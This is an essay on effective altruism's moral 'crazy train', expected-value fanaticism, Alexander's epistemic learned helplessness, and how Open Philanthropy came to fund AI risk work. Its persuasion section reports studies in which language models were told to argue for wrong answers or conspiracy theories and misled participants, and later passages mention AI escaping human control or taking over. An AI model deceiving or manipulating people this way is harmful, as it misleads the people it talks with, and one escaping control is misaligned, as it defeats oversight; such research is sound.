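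Cotra was more willing to commit fully to Bostrom's argument before she spent time on these puzzles. She formed no firm view on any of them, but they led her somewhere weirder than she was comfortable with, which gave her more sympathy for colleagues who had felt the same way one stop earlier. Discomfort is a poor guide to where to get off, though, because two people with different tolerances will choose different stops, and neither will be able to give the other a reason for the choice.

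### Can anyone get off on principle?

The blogger Sam Atis asked in 2022 what principles should decide when to get off the train. He was willing to accept the repugnant conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. But he was put off by a harsher version, in which enough of those barely good lives make up for many lives of torment. Peter McLaughlin replied that year that no principle would let people accept one and refuse the other, since both follow from the same starting point, so the train "might be an express service" with no stops along the way.

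The argument builds on a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. It assumes that a moral theory can compare any two options, a feature philosophers call universal domain, and that utility, meaning wellbeing, is one of the things that make an option better. Suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except perhaps utility. In A people keep their promises and nobody is tortured, and in B the opposite is true. Now suppose B's utility increases one unit at a time while everything else stays fixed.

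The theory can compare any two options, so B must either overtake A at some point or stay behind forever. If B overtakes A, enough utility outweighs any amount of torture and any number of broken promises. If it never does, the extra units of utility must eventually count for almost nothing.

Suppose A starts 100 points ahead of B, and B gains points for each unit of utility it produces. If every unit is worth one point, B overtakes A with the 101st. If the first unit is worth one point, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, B's total never exceeds two, and A stays ahead. But if the units are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and passes 100 after about 1.5 × 10⁴³ units. So A's lead is secure only if the values shrink fast enough that no amount of utility could add up to 100 points, and not merely if each extra unit counts for less. Longtermist calculations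 can involve numbers larger than 10⁴³, since one of Bostrom's estimates allows for 10⁵² future lives.

Effective altruists dislike both possibilities. The first takes them to crazy town, and the second conflicts with their insistence that helping a thousand people is much better than helping ten. McLaughlin added that Cowen's method can produce endless new absurdities. One starts with an easy choice and keeps adding tiny amounts of pleasure or probability to the worse side, as in Pascal's mugging.

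A ceiling may be easier to live with than McLaughlin allowed. If it were as high as a trillion lives, scale would still matter in every choice between malaria nets and preventing extinction, as long as only people alive today were at stake, but the figure of 10⁵² could not dominate. But any particular ceiling is arbitrary. It also makes the value of saving people here depend on how many happy people exist elsewhere, perhaps in galaxies that nobody will ever see. If enough of them existed to bring the total close to the ceiling, saving a billion lives on Earth would hardly count.

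### A button that doubles the world

One of the cases that put Atis off comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing a button has a 51 per cent chance of creating a new world and doubling all the utility in existence, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. The expected value of a press is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times what exists now, so someone who maximises expected utility should press. The same reasoning applies to every later press.

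| Presses | Expected value (start = 1) | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 4 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

After ten presses, the expected value is 22 per cent higher than at the start, and all of that value comes from a chance of about 1 in 840 that 1,024 worlds now exist. No stopping point maximises expected value, because each further press raises it by 2 per cent, but someone who never stops is certain to destroy everything.

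A gambler can refuse a similar bet with money and still maximise expected utility, because a second fortune adds less to a person's happiness than the first. That reasoning doesn't apply to Hurka's button, which doubles utility itself. Gamblers can also choose how much to stake, whereas anyone who presses the button must stake the whole world. At these odds, a gambler following the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run, would bet 2 per cent of it each time.

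### Ways to respond

The boldest response is to stay on the train and accept fanaticism, the view in decision theory that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism with an argument in small steps. It starts with the certainty of saving one life and compares this with a 99 per cent chance of saving some much larger number, which seems better. Each further step reduces the current probability by 1 per cent of its value and again raises the payoff enormously. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, and an option better than a second is also better than anything the second is better than, then the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

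Anyone who rejects the conclusion must hold either that the comparisons aren't transitive, or that at some step no payoff could make up for a trivial loss of probability. Both are hard to believe, which makes this the best argument for staying on the train. It doesn't show that any actual proposal offers such a payoff, or what to do when several long shots conflict.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised that second difficulty in *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* (2025). The effective altruist Vasco Grilo had recommended a charity that helps shrimp. He then counted the tiny worms that live in soil, about a billion for every person, and concluded that charities that save human lives do more good because they reduce the number of worms, though he later became unsure whether they do reduce it. Bentham's Bulldog pushed the method further. Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each has a one-in-ten-billion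 chance of being conscious, with a ten-billionth of a human's capacity for wellbeing, then together they matter in expectation as much as 10³⁰ people. A small chance that some religion is right about hell would outweigh even that. On this view, the method leads to a great many conclusions, often opposed to one another.

He proposed longtermism as a way out, arguing that people in the far future will be better placed to promote whatever turns out to matter most. One reader replied that this only adds "in the long term" to each of the strange conclusions without choosing between them. titotal pointed out that on many of these views the existence of people does more harm than good, which would make a large future the worst possible outcome, and worried that someone might try to end humanity because of a calculation error. Grilo objected that one cannot invent an astronomical payoff and then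 guess its probability separately, since bigger payoffs are often far less likely. The proposal also depends on later generations being wise and well-meaning, and people worried about AI doubt that they will be.

McLaughlin and Cowen would give up universal domain. Cowen told MacAskill in a 2022 interview that utilitarianism is a mid-scale theory, which works for questions such as whether rent control does any good but not for how to live one's life or how to value infinite worlds. McLaughlin, who was a little over 60 per cent confident in something like this view, would still use utilitarian reasoning to compare charities. On this view, as the utility in B grows, the choice between A and B eventually becomes one that no theory can settle, and people have to use their judgement. McLaughlin borrowed the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that people can have good reason to draw a line without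 having a principled place to draw it.

This stops the argument, which assumes that the two options can always be compared. But a donor still has to divide the money. Someone who gives $10,000 to malaria nets and $5,000 to AI safety has compared them in practice, whatever they believe in theory, and a critic can ask why the split wasn't the other way round. Cowen's limits also leave unclear how to treat AI risk, because a disaster that could kill everyone alive is much larger in scale than rent control but involves no infinities.

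MacAskill thought that people should be more ambitious in their moral reasoning than Cowen suggested. He proposed allowing for moral uncertainty, so that a theory with absurd implications gets less credence and other theories also count. McLaughlin answered that the usual ways of doing this bring back the same problem. For example, a donor might be 99 per cent confident in a theory on which one unit is at stake, and 1 per cent confident in another on which ten billion units are at stake. Weighted by credence, the second theory counts about a hundred million times as much as the first, so it still largely determines the donor's choice despite the donor's doubts about it.

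The result changes if a donor divides money among worldviews in proportion to their credibility, regardless of how much is at stake under each. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, recommends this for people who know that they reason imperfectly. A donor can set aside one share for shrimp, another for the far future and another for reliable help to people now. If one of these worldviews didn't deserve funding, only its share is wasted. Somebody still has to decide which worldviews are credible enough to get a share, and Chappell concedes that this is a judgement call and that the shares are somewhat arbitrary.

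He thinks speculative reasoning may add causes to the list, but it should not lead anyone to steal, kill or gamble with the world's existence. Calculations in favour of breaking ordinary rules are usually wrong, he argues, and the person doing them cannot tell when they are. He therefore finds it silly to treat warnings about AI as incitement to violence. Elections have high stakes too, and people can recognise that without supporting assassination. He doesn't think rejecting utilitarianism would help, because most moral theories that forbid acts like stealing and killing make exceptions when the stakes are high enough.

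Alexander declined to continue. In 2015 he noticed that animals should either not count at all or matter so much, given their numbers, that they overwhelm every other moral concern, since it would be a strange coincidence if their true weight were exactly the one that justified a balanced approach. He backed out of the argument for the sake of his sanity. When MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, Alexander set out what he would say about the repugnant conclusion if he had to "play the philosophy game", then wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to play. He did not claim that his compromise would hold up against the next objection.

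This can be defended, though it sounds like giving up. Saulius, a member of the effective altruism community, once concluded that the best possible future was one in which an AI filled the universe with tiny chips experiencing bliss, and that making this more likely should be the goal of his life. He did nothing about it, and when he asked himself why, he realised that the prospect made him sad. He decided that utilitarianism had been an approximation of his values that failed in an extreme case. A person whose values are not exactly utilitarian has a good reason to stop there. The danger is that someone who would rather not think about factory farms can use the same reasoning equally well.

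### Bankman-Fried and the warning about maximisation

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was for a time one of effective altruism's largest donors. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, released in March 2022, he agreed with Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt very strongly that utilitarians should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then offered him the doubling gamble, with a second Earth as the prize, and asked whether he would keep playing.

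Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would not just replace one that people would have settled anyway, and he asked how anybody could know that the offer was real. But he was willing to set those doubts aside and accept the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't lead to nonexistence. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied, because it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. He was right that this was possible, but the chance of surviving even ten rounds is about one in 840. He later said that his framework became unclear when infinite amounts of happiness were possible, and that he knew of nobody who had thought about infinities and felt good about their conclusions.

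FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding its customers, as Confino (2024) recounts in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. Cowen returned to the exchange in his blog post *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

Bankman-Fried's answer to a thought experiment is weak evidence that his fraud was the same gamble made with other people's money, and people who have never heard of expected value also steal. A careful utilitarian would have counted the likely harm to customers and to every cause that depended on the money. *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, an insider's attempt to explain FTX and several similar episodes, gives its own detailed hypothesis no more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. After the collapse, Sarah Constantin argued in *Why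 Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* against Bankman-Fried's view that altruists should keep taking such bets, but she did not want people to stop using probabilities or taking calculated risks.

Karnofsky had written about the broader danger two months before FTX failed. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he warned that maximising is dangerous unless one is sure of having the right thing to maximise. Effective altruists are trying to maximise something they can't define or measure, and they disagree about what it is. He expected that if they maximised without limits, some would lie to donors or break promises whenever this seemed to do more good. Even if four fifths of them thought utilitarianism supported honesty, the remaining fifth could make the community unusually untrustworthy, and might change the calculation for the rest.

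A defender of maximising can answer that lying usually has bad consequences, so anyone who maximised properly would be honest. Karnofsky largely agreed that dishonesty would be bad by most standards effective altruists might choose, but he doubted that this argument was convincing enough to keep everybody honest. He thought most effective altruists avoided the danger because they were reasonable people with mixed values, whose writing was more single-minded than their behaviour. After FTX he said he was more worried and would now tone down the essay's reassurances, but he wasn't sure what to do about the problem.

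### Where AI risk lies on the line

In Cotra's telling, people who get off early get off before existential risk takes over, so it is natural to assume that they leave AI risk behind as well. Several effective altruists have argued that they needn't. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021, Carl Shulman applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the American government will pay up to $4 million to save a life, then saving all 330 million Americans is worth about $1,300 trillion. Toby Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Removing a hundredth of a risk of extinction that large would be worth

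$1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100 ≈ $2.2 trillion,

even if nobody counted foreigners or future generations.

Alexander and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made simpler versions of the case in 2022. Alexander thought that people who hear that they and everyone they know might soon die don't need a theory about the far future. Nanda wrote that anyone who sees at least a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime has enough reason to act. He also wrote that longtermism was a distraction when introducing people to the subject.

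This is right about whether the danger deserves attention. The best reply is that longtermism also affects how strong the evidence has to be. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life saved, a billion dollars spent on malaria nets would save about 180,000 people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same money spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 44,000 to save as many lives in expectation. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, as in Bostrom's more modest estimate, it has to lower the risk by only one in 55 billion. A longtermist can therefore be badly wrong about a grant's chance of making a difference and still prefer it to the nets.

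Without longtermism, the case for AI safety also depends much more on the disputed probability of catastrophe. If losing control of AI means that everyone dies, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. A billion dollars would then need to remove only about one part in 2,200 of the risk to match the nets, which seems achievable. On Thorstad's figures, the risk is about one in five million, or roughly 1,800 expected deaths, and eliminating it would be worth about $10 million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even Thorstad's figure amounts to more than two billion expected deaths.

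People might also survive the loss of control that Carlsmith described, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have to ask how those people would fare under AI control. A takeover that killed everyone would be very different for them from one that left everyone comfortable but powerless.

One can also give the future some weight without letting it dominate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who values later wellbeing less than present wellbeing. In one version, the risk of extinction rises over time but stays below 0.000001, a deliberately tiny limit. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove this risk, particularly if the discount on the future is small and AI makes the economy grow quickly. So the case for reducing the risk doesn't require astronomical numbers of people, but its strength still depends on how much the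 future counts.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that, conversely, the practical case for longtermism depends partly on the arguments for AI risk, since many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. If those arguments are weak, that case is weaker too, and work on poverty or climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

The metaphor covers both strange moral claims, such as that a happy person who might exist in a billion years matters as much as a sick child, and predictions that once seemed strange, such as that machines may soon escape human control. Some of Cotra's colleagues got off the train for reasons of the second kind. She said in 2021 that paying untested people to train for AI safety research carried a higher risk of self-delusion than improving vaccine production, because there were no established experts to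 defer to and results would be slow to appear. Evidence about AI systems can reduce that worry, but no experiment can settle whether creating happy people is good.

By 2026 much of the community was presenting AI risk without the moral philosophy. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, as if the ideas were no longer needed once they had led people to the right problem. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2026 that the agreement on AI was a triumph of "something akin to sequence thinking", in which people concentrate on whichever step is in front of them. For example, an organisation hiring an accountant doesn't first have to persuade them about distant strangers or nuclear near-misses.

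Reardon thought this professional approach was worth trying, and saw a place for AI safety arguments that assume no particular values. But he worried that people who are given the conclusion never learn the reasoning behind it. He wanted recruits who had worked through the abstractions, debated Pascal's mugging and come to trust "the tools more than the conclusions". Such people would be better placed to notice if AI stopped being the most important problem, and more likely to stay on the train.

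How far effective altruists ride the train could matter if AI developers make their systems safe. Someone who cares only about the total amount of wellbeing might welcome a future run by happy machines, even with few humans in it. Someone who got off early would probably see that future as a terrible loss. The two can support the same research on keeping AI under control today and still want opposite outcomes once it works. Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead.

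## Epistemic learned helplessness

Nine years before he declined to play the philosophy game, Alexander argued that most people are right to ignore convincing arguments. He published *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) on LiveJournal and reposted it with small changes on Slate Star Codex in June 2019. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing something once somebody had proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but concluded a few hours later that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

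When he was young he read pseudohistory, including *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, but then the replies made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this several more times, and stopped only when he began reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky and had evidence that looked just as overwhelming. Nearly all of the theories had seemed proven to him, but they contradicted one another, so at most one could be true. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

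Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from their account, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness", and Alexander had given up on judging such arguments.

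He trusted his own reasoning in most cases and applied the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He thought the average uneducated person should apply it much more widely, because otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything. He also approved of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until many others have confirmed them. But he was glad that some people never become helpless in this way, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it.

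### When a convincing argument is no evidence

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gives the logic in a brief aside. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence, and a person should keep their prior. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and would find the case for it convincing 90 per cent of the time whether it was true or false. After being convinced, the reader should put its probability at

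(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1 per cent.

If false theories would convince the reader only 30 per cent of the time, the result is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3 per cent.

To reach even odds, the reader would have to fall for fewer than one false theory in a hundred. Few people know how often false arguments fool them. Alexander could roughly estimate his own rate from reading rival crackpots, because anyone who finds four incompatible theories convincing has been wrong at least three times.

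The calculation leaves the probability at 1 per cent, although Alexander wrote that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility that you might be right". The difference between 1 per cent and zero hardly matters for Bronze Age history, but it matters a great deal for a disaster that could kill everyone, where Nanda thought a 1 per cent chance was reason enough to act. Someone who learns nothing from the argument about AI may still have to take the danger seriously, depending on the probability they started with, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

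A commenter on the 2013 version noticed another gap. If half of a person's beliefs are false but 90 per cent of the arguments they hear have true conclusions, they would do better to accept every argument they hear. Another reader questioned how someone who hears mostly true conclusions could come to hold so many false beliefs, but the example still shows that the source of an argument matters. A student who cannot follow a proof in a textbook should still expect the theorem to be true, but being unable to fault a book about Atlantis is not a good reason to believe it.

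Alexander's policy is stricter than cluster thinking. A cluster thinker who sandboxes an argument limits its weight but still lets it tip a close decision, while Alexander gives it no weight. The policy also differs from ordinary deference. *Trust the experts* (2025) defends deference on the grounds that each expert knows a different part of a subject, so their average view is a better guess than any individual's, and that contrarians are wrong even more often than the majority. Alexander's reason is that he cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in certain fields, which would be true even if those fields had no experts. Closed-minded people tend to think the other side's arguments are bad, but Alexander admits that he can't find anything wrong with them.

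### Does persuasiveness track accuracy?

Alexander was generalising from his own reading. Researchers can now test the idea on thousands of people by telling the same language model to argue for a true claim or a false one.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either a person paid to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised this by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction.

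The quiz takers went along with Claude 88.6 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. Much of this gap must come from what they already knew rather than from skill at spotting bad arguments. Even if the whole gap reflected that skill, finding an argument persuasive would raise a 1 per cent prior in its conclusion to only about 1.9 per cent.

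Some quiz takers also learned to be wary. After they had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. As the quiz went on, people became harder to mislead, with no significant fall in their willingness to follow good advice. This is better than ignoring every argument, but they could do it because they knew some of the answers. A reader who knows nothing about the Bronze Age can't learn to be wary of Velikovsky this way, because they will never catch him in a mistake.

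Conspiracy theories are closer to Alexander's case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model, which argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. However, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one.

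In a later experiment, one participant began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after a conversation with the model, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Alexander had a similar experience with Velikovsky and his critics. In the first experiment, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, so people can recover if they hear the other side. But the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, which is help that readers of rival histories don't get.

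Costello and colleagues then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted conspiracies, belief now rose by only 4.6 points, while debunking them still lowered belief by 11 points. The instruction worked partly because the model sometimes refused to make the case or argued against the theory instead. Even so, belief in the theories rose in the conversations with the most accurate claims. A reader could check every fact and still be misled by what the model had left out.

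The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, but could also make it less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions.

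When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded participants. They apparently responded to the amount of evidence, whether or not it was true. This doesn't show that they reached false conclusions, since a political opinion cannot be checked like a quiz answer.

These results support Alexander's view of what happens when people spend a few minutes on an argument about something they are unsure of. They are much weaker evidence about people who study a subject for months and discuss it with critics, as many readers of arguments about AI risk have done.

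### Taking ideas seriously

The complaint from Alexander's friend reflects an ideal of the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong. The site's page *Taking Ideas Seriously* describes the habit of noticing when a new idea should have major consequences. Some scientists lack this habit and never apply what they know about evidence to their religion or politics. People who do apply ideas across different parts of their lives change their minds faster, but the page warns that they can also fall for convincing arguments that are wrong.

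Alexander thought that taking ideas seriously is a mistake for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, and that it should be the last reasoning skill anyone learns. The people he knew who were best at it were also the cleverest, and he suspected this was because it would soon have been disastrous for anyone less clever. He thought it commendable that even they did not act on the simulation argument, the doomsday argument or Pascal's mugging, although he had never heard a coherent refutation of any of the three.

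Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) describes a different danger, that reason can lead people to act on beliefs that were harmless only as long as nobody drew conclusions from them. People who grow up with a religion learn which of its commands they can ignore, but converts often try to obey them all. Goetz remembered missionaries' stories about new converts who read the Bible and then refused to let women teach them. He compared the unspoken knowledge of what to ignore to immunity against a disease, and reason can destroy that immunity. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* paraphrases him as saying that someone who believes P and then learns that P implies Q has to believe Q, however bad an idea P was.

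So even a person who is very good at detecting false arguments, which Alexander was not, could reach a bad conclusion. Goetz's convert may have made no logical mistake. Likewise, the premise that starts Cotra's train seems harmless until somebody draws conclusions from it. Goetz suggested treating a feeling of repulsion as a warning, which is roughly how Saulius decided where to stop.

That warning can also protect terrible practices. In Goetz's own example, Americans professed that all people were equal, but their blind spots were so large that they did not free their slaves. The people who followed the belief to its conclusion were right. One reader suggested a simpler reason that converts are zealous, which is that lukewarm people seldom convert.

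Both writers also used terrorism as an example. Goetz cited research on 75 Muslim terrorists, more than half of whom had been to a Western college. Alexander speculated that a clever engineer may never have been harmed by believing a bad argument, and so has no defence against a convincing one for terrorism. The terrorists' education is weak evidence about their reasoning, because a group that plans attacks abroad has obvious uses for educated recruits with visas.

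### Frozen errors and rival authorities

Anyone who ignores convincing arguments will keep the mistakes they started with. A reader of the 2013 essay objected that ordinary people already ignore such arguments too much, and said he would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander replied that there would be many new homeopaths and terrorists for each person whose thinking improved, but neither he nor the reader had any figures.

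In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them before they turned out to be right, and he was not too impressed. This is somewhat reassuring for people who defer to scientists, but ten names from one list cannot show how often a consensus is wrong.

A law student who commented on the 2019 repost had been studying American eugenics, and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 with only one dissent. Someone who ignored clever arguments and trusted the ordinary feeling that the state should not sterilise people would have been right, but someone who deferred to respected experts would probably have been wrong. Alexander's policy combines these two habits, which led to opposite conclusions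 about eugenics, though both lead people to reject Velikovsky.

Other readers said that judging arguments is easier than Alexander thought. One who had been confused about advanced AI read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and became fairly confident. Another had followed the debate between creationists and biologists until it became clear who was right. Alexander answered that evolution is a special case, because biologists have rebutted creationists point by point, while historians rarely do this for pseudohistorians.

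By that standard, the argument about AI risk is better suited to independent judgement than ancient history, since critics and defenders have answered each other in detail. But a reader who is convinced by Soares's review of Carlsmith's report, and then by Thorstad's, is in the same position as Alexander, who found both Velikovsky and his critics convincing.

Such a reader needs to know whom to trust, which Alexander himself found difficult. The 2013 essay mentions *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that made a strong case that the medical establishment could be badly wrong, and he could not tell whether its author was another Velikovsky. He gives a later example in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, where he wanted to know whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder occurs only in certain cultures. A Slate article cited five studies to show that it does, and a Vox article cited about as many to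 show that it doesn't. Each blamed the opposite view on sexism. The advice to trust experts does little to help a reader choose between the two articles.

The split is wider on AI. *Wizards and prophets of AI* reports that Alexander put the chance of doom at 33 per cent, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson implied it was below 2 per cent. Cowen thought nobody could know, and the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes strong disagreement among forecasters too.

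People who distrust their own judgement cannot conclude from this disagreement that the risk is negligible. If they give Alexander's estimate one tenth of the weight and assume that everyone else's is zero, they still end up with 3.3 per cent. A sceptic can fairly reply that the same calculation would give weight to anyone who confidently predicts doom. To prevent that, people have to decide who counts as an authority on AI, which requires some of the judgement they hoped to avoid using.

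### How Alexander can take AI risk seriously

Neither Alexander's essay on helplessness nor his *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* mentions AI risk, but together they suggest how he might reconcile helplessness with concern about AI risk. In the second essay, he describes how, as a teenager, he read Graham Hancock's *Fingerprints of the Gods* and came to believe in a lost civilisation like Atlantis. Sceptics told him that only stupid or racist people believed such things. But he had learned to scuba dive, visited a site where Hancock said there were underwater pyramids, and seen them for himself.

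He took about five years to change his mind. As in the earlier essay, he noticed that the Atlantis books contradicted one another. He also studied some history and learned enough geology to understand how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial, so he did not rely on deference alone. He now thinks that everyone in a free society will eventually have to form their own opinion about something, and will do it better with practice. He recommends practising on questions that experts have already settled, such as whether the drug ivermectin works against Covid-19. A person can work through the studies, compare their conclusion with the experts' and find out where their own reasoning went wrong.

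This would make helplessness a policy for subjects that a person hasn't learned to judge, and allow independent reasoning where the experts are divided. Alexander reasons about AI for himself. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he responds to people who see no need to worry yet because they think a genius must first discover the secret of true intelligence. He explains how a program can learn to play Go by playing against itself a huge number of times. He also warns readers to expect mistakes, because he is confused about how modern AI works.

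That admission weakens the reconciliation. Alexander's policy is meant for fields a person knows little about, and he never says how much knowledge is enough. He could point out that nearly all archaeologists reject Velikovsky, while AI researchers have not rejected the case for AI risk in the same way. This important difference removes one reason to think the case is wrong, but it doesn't show that Alexander, or a reader who agrees with him, can tell a good argument about AI from a bad one. A better test, based on his advice about practice, is to write down what one expects AI systems to do and see how often it happens.

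## How Open Philanthropy acted on its doubts about AI arguments

A funder has to decide how far to trust the argument about AI every time it sets a budget. Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who would later become effective altruists. He took about eight years to accept it. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donors could do much good through the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

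### The 2012 critique

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, so in May 2012 Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood its case, somebody might build a machine far more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years, and the machine would pursue whatever goal it had. Unless its builders took great care to make that goal "Friendly", meaning compatible with what people want, the machine would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to make the goal Friendly.

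Karnofsky doubted that anyone could rely on such a theory. He imagined the institute designing a Friendly goal and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checking the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the staff then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. This is an objection to the institute's remedy, and if anything it makes advanced AI sound more dangerous.

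Karnofsky preferred AI that works as a tool. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could also work this way, which would be much safer and would let people experiment. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

He also found its scenario too specific. He thought specialised systems might change the world so much before a general one arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, like a design for Facebook made before computers existed. He was more than 90 per cent confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

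Much of the critique was about the institute itself. Few impressive people had endorsed its arguments, and its staff had passed up chances to test their abilities on something measurable. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky weighed these signs alongside his objections without trying to combine them into one estimate, an approach he named cluster thinking two years later.

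Supporters often told him the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. But he considered existential risk a fairly promising cause, and advised donors who were set on it to put money aside for other organisations. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

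### What the experts' silence meant

By June 2014, when GiveWell published the essay on cluster thinking, Karnofsky's best guess was that people were neglecting AI risk without a good reason. In September 2016, he explained why he had changed his mind, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

His main doubt had always been that hardly any experts endorsed the institute's arguments. He had assumed that any really important subject has a community of qualified people who study it, so he inferred that these people knew of strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to publish them. His best guess was that the counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

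Karnofsky was able to check this theory after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned from them that most of their colleagues either had no interest in the risks or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and had no specific reasons to dismiss it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The book's critics didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none of them used his argument about tools. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

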